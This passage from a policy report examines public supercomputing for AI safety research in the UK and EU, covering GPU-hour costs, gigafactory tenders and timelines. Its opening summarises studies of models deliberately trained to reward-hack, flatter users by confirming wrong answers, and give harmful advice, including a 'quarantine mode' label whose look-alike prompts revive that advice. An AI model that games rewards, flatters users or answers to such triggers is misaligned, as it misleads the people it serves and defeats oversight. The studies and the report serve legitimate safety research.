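In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), who both work at UK AISI, studied what happens when a model that already has a bad habit is trained on its own answers. Developers often use this kind of training to improve a model, for example by having it answer a question several times and keeping the answer it is most confident in. Africa and Mani started with models that other people had already trained.

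They deliberately gave open-weight models one of four faults. Some models learned to cheat on tests by exploiting loopholes, known as reward hacking. Others learned sycophancy, and would confirm a user's wrong answer to a sum. A third group learned to give risky advice, which tends to spread into wider misbehaviour, and a fourth to rely on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. The researchers used five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, repeating each experiment five times, and two with 70 billion parameters, without repeats:

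(5 models × 4 faults × 5 repeats) + (2 models × 4 faults) = 108 faulty models

Africa and Mani planned to put each model through seven kinds of consistency training, for up to 756 further training runs. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, and two reduced the wider misbehaviour in about 75%. Sycophancy usually got worse, decreasing in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. They suggest that this kind of training removes erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Developers who use it should therefore check for sycophancy afterwards.

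The study did not repeat its experiments with the largest models "due to compute". UK AISI has its own share of Isambard-AI, so this suggests that even its staff have to ration large experiments. The lack of repeats makes the results less certain for the 70-billion-parameter models, which are the ones in the study closest in size to those people use.

The Geodesic study used much larger models. Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that mixes good and bad examples because they cannot separate the two. O'Brien, Young and colleagues first taught a model about an imaginary quarantine mode, labelled with an invented word, in which AIs are allowed to misbehave for research. They then trained it on harmful advice while telling it that it was in this mode. Finally, they removed the label and checked whether the model still behaved badly.

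The quarantine method partly worked. With an open-weight Nvidia model of 120 billion parameters, the most broadly trained version gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not learned about the quarantine mode. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. But a much simpler existing method reduced harmful advice further and worked about as well on the other misbehaviour. It involves telling the model during the harmful training that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice. The quarantine method also gave unreliable results on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the quarantine instructions could bring the bad behaviour back.

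If the team had used only the 120-billion-parameter model, it could not have known how much the method depended on the model and the training settings. Testing a method on models of several sizes takes a large machine, even though each training run is short. At 16 bytes per parameter, fully retraining the 120-billion-parameter model requires at least 20 of Isambard-AI's GPUs for memory alone, and the largest model would require at least 92.

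### Which studies needed a public supercomputer

The table estimates the main computing work in four of the studies, assuming 40% efficiency except for *Alignment Pretraining*, which reports its own figure. Commercial prices are again based on $2 per GPU hour. Africa and Mani's total is harder to estimate because it depends on how much text each of their many models produced.

| Study | Work | GPU hours | Commercial price |
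|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 72 models from scratch | About 175,000 | $350,000 |
| Tice and colleagues | 3 models from scratch | About 60,000 | $120,000 |
| *Inoculation Midtraining* | Each version of the 120-billion-parameter model | Up to 430 | $860 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Each full-length attack | About 9 | $18 |

The nine largest models account for almost three-quarters of the poisoning study's computing time. Each had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, which takes about 14,000 GPU hours. Anthropic could easily pay for this, but few university groups could. *Alignment Pretraining* might not have happened without free time on a public machine, although it is hard to be sure because Cambridge Inference also supported the work.

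The two cheaper projects could have used commercial cloud. Finding dozens of well-connected GPUs for short periods would have been the harder task for the Geodesic study. All the figures exclude failed runs, testing and generating training documents, so the real totals were higher.

Many useful safety experiments need far less computing power than a national machine provides, so a researcher who fine-tunes a few small models often has no reason to apply for one. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports a total of about 100 H100 hours, most of them on a cluster of eight GPUs, which would cost around $200 to rent. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which studies how to stop models picking up bad behaviour from harmful training data, used two clusters at the University of Bonn, with German federal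 and state funding.

More public computing would be most useful for repeating large experiments. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and Africa and Mani did the same with their biggest ones. To train all four versions in *Alignment Pretraining* three times each would take:

4 × 3 × 20,000 = 240,000 GPU hours

This is about 0.5% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, and within the range of the government's 2026 open-access call. It would show how much the results vary by chance.

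Public computing can also help groups that never use the machine. *Alignment Pretraining* used the ordinary model published with *Deep Ignorance*, which saved the Geodesic team a training run of about 20,000 GPU hours. Both teams released sets of models that differ only in their training data, so other researchers can compare the models' activations on a single GPU.

The five studies contain few of the experiments outsiders would need to check whether a particular company's new model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two released models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (the latter through OpenAI's own interface), but they did so to test their theory about poisoning. UK AISI may well use Isambard-AI to test newly released open-weight models, but it would not necessarily publish the results.

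### How much of the computing time goes to safety

A reasonable measure of safety research's share would be the proportion of GPU hours that go to projects whose main aim is to find, measure or prevent harmful behaviour in AI models. Counting projects alone would give a 5,000-hour trial the same weight as a million-hour training run.

Some projects are hard to classify under this rule. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026), which credits Isambard-AI, examines whether systems that generate medical images leak patients' data or treat groups unequally. This is scrutiny of AI models, but it has little to do with the dangers UK AISI investigates. A careful count would give totals with and without such projects.

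Titles can also mislead. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) also used Isambard-AI, and a search for "alignment" would find it. There the word appears to have a technical meaning, which is steering a generative model towards outputs that score well on a chosen measure. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, would be easy to miss in a list of short titles.

Many other papers acknowledge Isambard-AI. *Spectral Diffusion for Protein Dynamics* (2026) used it to study proteins, *Challenging Atomistic Foundation Models on Disordered Carbons* (2026) to study carbon materials, and *A Cross-Domain Simulator and Benchmark for Uncertainty Quantification in Global 21-cm Inference* (2026) to study radio signals from the early universe. Others built new models, including *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which used historical text as training data. These few examples show the variety of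 work on the machine, but not what share of it is science, model building or safety.

Even a complete collection of papers would not show how much safety research has used the public machines. Papers often acknowledge several computing centres without specifying which work ran at each, as in the poisoning study. They come out months after the computing is finished, and failed projects may never produce one. Government evaluators and companies also have reasons to keep some of their work private.

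A list of awards with the hours for each project would be much better evidence. The UK government's guidance on the AIRR gives healthcare and clean energy as examples of how researchers used its first phase, but does not list the awards. Individual awards do have reference numbers. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026), a study of drug discovery, gives its number as AIRR-GW-2026-01-01, in which "GW" presumably stands for Gateway. If UKRI published the title, hours and a short summary for each award, outsiders could count the safety projects. They would still miss those that UK AISI runs in its own share of the machine, unless the institute published a total.

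This evidence does not allow a reliable estimate of safety research's share of computing time. The four studies in the table used roughly 240,000 GPU hours for the work listed there, which would be 0.5% of Isambard-AI's capacity for one year even if all of it had run on that machine. The government offered 8 million hours in its AI for Science call alone, and a single start-up backed by Sovereign AI can receive 1 million, about four times the total for the four studies. UK AISI's unpublished work could make the true total for safety research many times larger.

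These figures cannot be applied to the EU, because all five studies used British machines. The Bonn study is one example of European safety research on a university's own computers, and it can't be used to estimate how many other groups use LUMI, Leonardo or JUPITER. EuroHPC requires its users to acknowledge it in their publications, so researchers could count papers there too. That count would have the same weaknesses as one for Isambard-AI, and would also have to separate the EU's share of each machine from the host country's.

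## The planned expansion: EU gigafactories and the UK's twentyfold target

The EU and the UK both plan to greatly expand public computing for AI by 2030. The EU intends to buy time at up to seven AI gigafactories, very large sites that industry-led consortia would build and run. The first will probably not open before the second half of 2028. The UK government has promised to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold. Neither the EU regulation on gigafactories nor the British guidance on the AIRR reserves a stated amount of the new capacity for examining AI models.

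### How the EU pays for a gigafactory

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows EuroHPC to support gigafactories. It states that Europe's most advanced AI factories can mainly develop mid-sized models. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory. JUPITER has about 24,000, so the minimum is 75,000.

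Unlike EuroHPC's existing supercomputers, which are public, a gigafactory would belong mostly to a consortium of companies, investors and public bodies. Under Article 12b of the regulation, the EU can either pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure and own that part of it, or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. One or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium pays for everything else, including electricity and staff.

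Public access time is proportional to public money. If the EU and one country each paid for 17% of the processors, each would get 17% of the time. For its first tender EuroHPC chose to buy time instead, so the number of hours will depend on what the winning consortia charge. The EU has up to €1 billion for the first phase and will pay it out over five years. At €2 for an hour on the equivalent of one H100, that would buy:

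€1 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ €2 = 100 million GPU hours a year

This is about twice what Isambard-AI could provide if every GPU ran all year, and the participating states' money would buy at least as much again. The real price could be quite different. The worked examples in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) use prices of €2 to €3.50 per chip hour, but only to show how EuroHPC will score the bids.

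Evaluators would need little of this time. The monthly tests of new open-weight models estimated earlier would take less than 0.5% of the EU's share. Whether evaluators get the time depends on the access rules.

### Who may use the EU's share

Article 12b does not mention the AI Office or the evaluation of AI models. Four of its provisions could still help evaluators.

| Provision | Evaluators who could benefit | Main limit |
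|---|---|---|
| Free access for bodies governed by public law | The AI Office, UK AISI, public universities | Gives no priority |
| Reserved capacity and scheduling priority for EU-funded research | Safety groups with EU research grants | Probably excludes a regulator's investigations |
| Special rules for strategic and security-related projects | Any the Governing Board chooses to include | Depends entirely on the Board |
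| Free time for projects that develop open frontier models | Anyone who later studies the models | The time itself goes to developers |

Free access is open to users in the EU and in countries associated with certain EU programmes, including Horizon Europe. The UK has joined Horizon Europe, so UK AISI and British universities should be eligible. A private non-profit evaluator is not a public body, but it might qualify under another part of the same provision, which gives small companies free time for innovation. EuroHPC requires users to publish their results in return for free time on its existing machines, but Article 12b does not. The lack of a publication requirement would suit a regulator with confidential findings, although the Governing Board could add one.

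The second provision is the strongest. The Council instructed the Board to reserve computing resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, with "guaranteed availability and scheduling priority". A university group with a Horizon Europe grant to study deception in AI models would therefore qualify for both. The AI Office might qualify for neither, because investigating a company is regulation rather than research. It could benefit indirectly if the Commission funded research into better tests.

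The Board must also write specific rules for projects that are strategic for the EU or related to security. The Council did not define either term. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid seems a reasonable candidate for the security rules, and the AI Office's whole testing programme could count as strategic. To adopt the rules, the Board needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of their population. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can therefore block rules that leave evaluators out, but it cannot adopt rules alone. The regulation sets no deadline, so if the Board has not yet adopted the rules, evaluators still have time to ask to be included.

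The provision on open frontier models could eventually matter more to outside researchers than GPU time. The EU may give free computing time to European projects that develop such models, which it must choose through an open competition. The developers would have to make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. If that included the weights, outsiders could examine a frontier model closely. But the Council did not specify that "open" means publishing the weights or the training data, and it described the models as drivers of innovation rather than objects of study.

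In the first phase, the EU's share of computing time would be too small to train a frontier model quickly. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 100 million GPU hours is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. Repeating Grok 4's training would take three and a half years of the EU's entire share. The participating states could add some of their own time, and newer chips may run more efficiently, but the programme's first phase is much better suited to examining frontier models than to creating them.

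Each gigafactory must also report to the Board every January on how users spent the EU's computing time the previous year. If the Board published these figures by type of project, outsiders could see how much time went to evaluators, which they cannot see for the existing machines.

### What the tender asks for

The tender has two categories, called lots, and two phases.

| | Lot 1, medium-sized | Lot 2, large |
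|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum computing power supply in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would together have the equivalent of 220,000 H100s in the first phase, 40 times the size of Isambard-AI. After expansion they would have 600,000, which is 28% of what the two largest American AI data centres have today.

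Consortia will install far fewer chips than that, because EuroHPC counts a newer chip as several H100s. One Nvidia Vera Rubin chip counts as 7.26 H100s, so a large project could meet its first target with about 5,500 of them, roughly the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI.

The 17% limit still applies, so a large project has to spend at least €1.18 billion on computing infrastructure in the first phase to receive the full €200 million. For 5,500 chips, that would be more than €210,000 each, which seems far too much even with servers and networks included. A consortium would therefore probably have to build well beyond the minimum to get the full amount. If the consortia build less, the EU will spend less than €1 billion and get fewer hours than estimated earlier.

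### What evaluators could do there

EuroHPC JU will buy computing time as services in three layers. The first gives expert users direct control over the hardware. The second adds ready-made software for training and running models, and the third offers models that the gigafactory already has running. The third layer will get half of the time in Lot 1 and 40% in Lot 2.

All three layers would be useful for examining models. Researchers who study activations or build isolated networks for agents need the first, and those who fine-tune models could use the second. Evaluators could use the third to query an open-weight model without loading it or waiting in a queue, if the gigafactory offers the model they need. The services resemble a commercial cloud more than a traditional supercomputer, and could include Kubernetes, which would let evaluators keep a model running permanently.

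The third layer also includes tools for checking whether an AI system complies with the AI Act. EuroHPC lists these among services for public authorities and smaller companies, which suggests that users would mostly check their own systems, though independent evaluators might be able to use them too. Bidders have little incentive to make the tools good, since the whole third layer counts for 6.25% of the final score and compliance tools are only one part of it.

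The specifications give priority to very large jobs rather than urgent ones. When the public authorities ask for a single large block of processors for "exceptionally heavy workloads", such as training a large model, a consortium need only make its best efforts to provide it, and commercial customers will be using the same machine. This clause would not help an evaluator who needs 80 GPUs this week, because that job is urgent but not heavy. The Board's own rules would have to cover urgent tests.

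The security requirements are more promising. Consortia must keep operational data in the EU, screen users and protect the site against foreign access. EuroHPC also gives credit for isolating sensitive work from other users, which could help persuade a developer to place a closed model's weights there. But it does not require gigafactories to be able to handle classified information, so tests that draw on state secrets, such as some tests related to weapons of mass destruction, may have to run elsewhere.

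The consortium's members could create a conflict of interest. According to the legal news site El Derecho, Spain's bid, for example, includes Multiverse Computing, which compresses AI models, as well as the Spanish government, Catalonia's regional government, Banco Santander, ACS and Telefónica. A company that makes AI models could therefore help run a machine that outsiders use to examine its models or its competitors'. The regulation requires stronger conflict-of-interest safeguards when a consortium includes suppliers of the technology, but does not mention AI developers. An evaluator would want a guarantee that no other customer or consortium member could see its work.

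### Objections to the programme

Most of the up to €5 billion that the EU expects to contribute is not yet secured. Only €1 billion comes from its current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has yet to adopt, and on a successor to EuroHPC. If all seven projects go ahead and qualify for the full amount, matching national money brings firm public funding for the first phase to about €2 billion, or 7% of the €30 billion the Commission hopes to mobilise. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, also points out that the chips will still be American.

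The planned public support has also halved from the original €20 billion, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*.

Under EuroHPC's plan, private investors would pay for most of the construction. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, so the €200 million to €400 million of public money in the first phase would cover between 4% and 10% of the cost. The EU and member states also promise to buy computing time, which makes it easier for consortia to raise private money, and they expect more than €20 billion from investors (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). This could work if the consortia find enough other customers.

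It is unclear whether there are enough customers. By 22 October 2026, three weeks before the original deadline, EuroHPC had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is only weak evidence of low demand, because bidders often submit at the last moment and these bids can run to 300 pages. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has pointed to the strong interest in 2025. She told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had expected four or five responses to its first request for ideas and received 77, covering 60 locations (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)).

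But those 77 responses show that companies were interested in building gigafactories, which doesn't mean other companies wanted to rent them. They also don't commit anyone to spend billions. The better test will be how many bids come with financing and customers, which is why EuroHPC has made financial feasibility 40% of the first part of its assessment.

Weak demand would leave a gigafactory with GPUs that evaluators could use at short notice, but the gigafactory could also run out of money. If it relied instead on a few large customers, these might well be cloud companies and AI developers, whose contracts could take up most of its computing capacity.

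Two German AI associations, KI Bundesverband (2026) and the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, raised a related concern in a joint letter in March 2026, asking EuroHPC to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies. EuroHPC's rules partly meet this request. The lead member of each consortium must be under European control, but foreign cloud companies can take part and can rent capacity that they manage themselves. The EU has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware, El Derecho reports. These agreements address the risk of a shortage but do not reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers. To reduce that dependence, EuroHPC asks for European software within four years of opening and encourages, but does not require, European chips in the second phase.

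### Delays and the earliest opening date

The European Commission once expected to choose the gigafactory sites by the end of 2025. After the Council changed the law in January 2026, the Commission planned to open the tender in the first quarter of that year, while EuroHPC JU gave the date as "February 2026 or later". The tender opened on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November.

In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November it extended the deadline for medium-sized projects again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). According to El Derecho, the deadline for large projects has since moved to 30 December, although EuroHPC's page still listed 3 December as of 24 November.

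Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said that member states had asked for it. Some countries interested in the smaller sites still had to arrange their budgets and hold parliamentary votes, she said in Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. EuroHPC will reject a bid if the host country has not formally promised its share. By the launch, 18 member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

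Virkkunen also hoped that the projects could start within a year. Diário de Notícias took this to mean that the first large site would be ready in December 2027. ECO quotes her as speaking of decisions and the start of the projects, which fits the tender better. After signing its contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to install the first processors and pass a technical audit. The table assumes that this takes the full 18 months.

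| | Large projects | Medium-sized projects |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for bids | 30 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Contract, if signed three months later | End of March 2027 | Early May 2027 |
| Opening | End of September 2028 | Early November 2028 |
| Opening, if signed in November 2027 | May 2029 | May 2029 |

Three months is optimistic, because technical and financial experts have to assess each bid before the Governing Board chooses the winners and then approves the contracts. But El Derecho and the news agency Agence Europe both report that construction should begin in 2027, so autumn 2028 is a realistic estimate for the earliest large site.

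A consortium that already has a building could move faster. e15 reports that České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to host a gigafactory, has started work on a data centre near Prague and will open it even if its bid fails. If a project like this signed in May 2027 and needed only a year, evaluators could be using it by May 2028.

The full-sized gigafactories will take longer. The money for expansion cannot arrive before 2028, and each consortium then has up to 12 months to install the remaining processors. A site that opened in September 2028 and began expanding immediately would reach full size by September 2029, if the EU had agreed its next budget on time.

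### The UK's twentyfold target

In January 2025 the UK government promised to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion to this. It also expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by then. Its guidance does not define the starting point for the twentyfold increase. When ministers made the promise, only 168 of Isambard-AI's GPUs had launched. If they meant the complete machine, which seems more likely, the target would be at least:

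20 × 5,448 = 108,960 H100 equivalents

That is slightly more than one large gigafactory at its minimum full size. The UK would own this capacity outright, whereas the EU will buy only part of each gigafactory's computing time.

The budget looks tight but not impossible. On EuroHPC's scale, the UK could add the missing 103,500 H100 equivalents with about 14,300 Vera Rubin chips. An extra £1 billion is about £70,000 ($93,000) per chip. Zenith's chips probably cost about half that, including servers and network, but they are much slower. The £1 billion may also have to cover buildings, electricity and staff. By 2030 Isambard-AI will be near the end of its expected life, so the government may also have to replace the capacity it started with.

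Zenith is a small first step. If it has 1,000 to 1,200 GPUs, as its £36 million budget suggests, it adds the equivalent of 2,300 to 2,800 H100s, or 2% to 3% of the increase needed.

The Edinburgh supercomputer, due in 2027, would arrive before any gigafactory. But it began separately from the AIRR, so it may not count towards the twentyfold target. It also has to serve scientists who run high-precision simulations, which need different hardware from AI. It could still be important for UK AISI, which claims priority there as well as on the AIRR.

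The government has not said how much of the expanded AIRR will go to safety work. UK AISI's guaranteed share will grow with the AIRR if it is a percentage, but not if it is a fixed number of GPU hours. One per cent of the expanded service would be about 1,090 H100 equivalents, providing 9.5 million GPU hours a year. That is more than the government offered to all researchers in its open-access call of June 2026. UK AISI could pass most of it to university safety groups and still have plenty for its own tests.

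### Building schedules and model releases

Public computing projects take years, while developers release new models every few months.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, from preview to public weights | 23 days |
| Anthropic, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 4 months |
| Zenith, from announcement to first users | About 7 months |
| Isambard-AI, from choice of site to full launch | 22 months |
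| Gigafactories, from the EU's action plan of April 2025 to a first opening in September 2028 | About 3½ years |
| AIRR expansion, from promise to target | About 5 years |

Between the opening of the gigafactory tender on 30 July 2026 and the end of October, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, and EuroHPC extended the tender deadline. If a leading developer keeps releasing a model every four months, it will release five or six between December 2026 and the end of September 2028. The first gigafactory will therefore come too late to help examine any of them at release.

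One advantage of a long wait is that the chips will be newer. Isambard-AI's GPU design was already about three years old when the full machine launched. EuroHPC rewards bidders for using the latest processors, which will have more memory and better support for compressed models.

Models may also become much larger by 2028. Moonshot AI went from about 1 trillion parameters in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3 a year later. At that rate, its models would have around 27 trillion by autumn 2028. In Kimi K3's compressed format, the weights would take up about 15,000 gigabytes and need at least 157 of Isambard-AI's GPUs.

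Two models from one company are a poor basis for a forecast, and a model that large might be too expensive for its developer to run. But even at that size, each copy would take up only 3% of Isambard-AI. Long agent tests would need several copies, and a full fine-tuning run would need far more memory, so the new machines would make a real difference to both. For most other tests of open-weight models, the existing machines could be enough until the gigafactories open, if evaluators can get the GPUs quickly.

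EuroHPC could arrange that long before it has any new hardware. Its Governing Board can allocate time without a competition, and could use that power to set aside a small part of JUPITER for urgent model tests in 2027. The Board could then see how often evaluators use this share, and draw on that experience to write the gigafactory rules.
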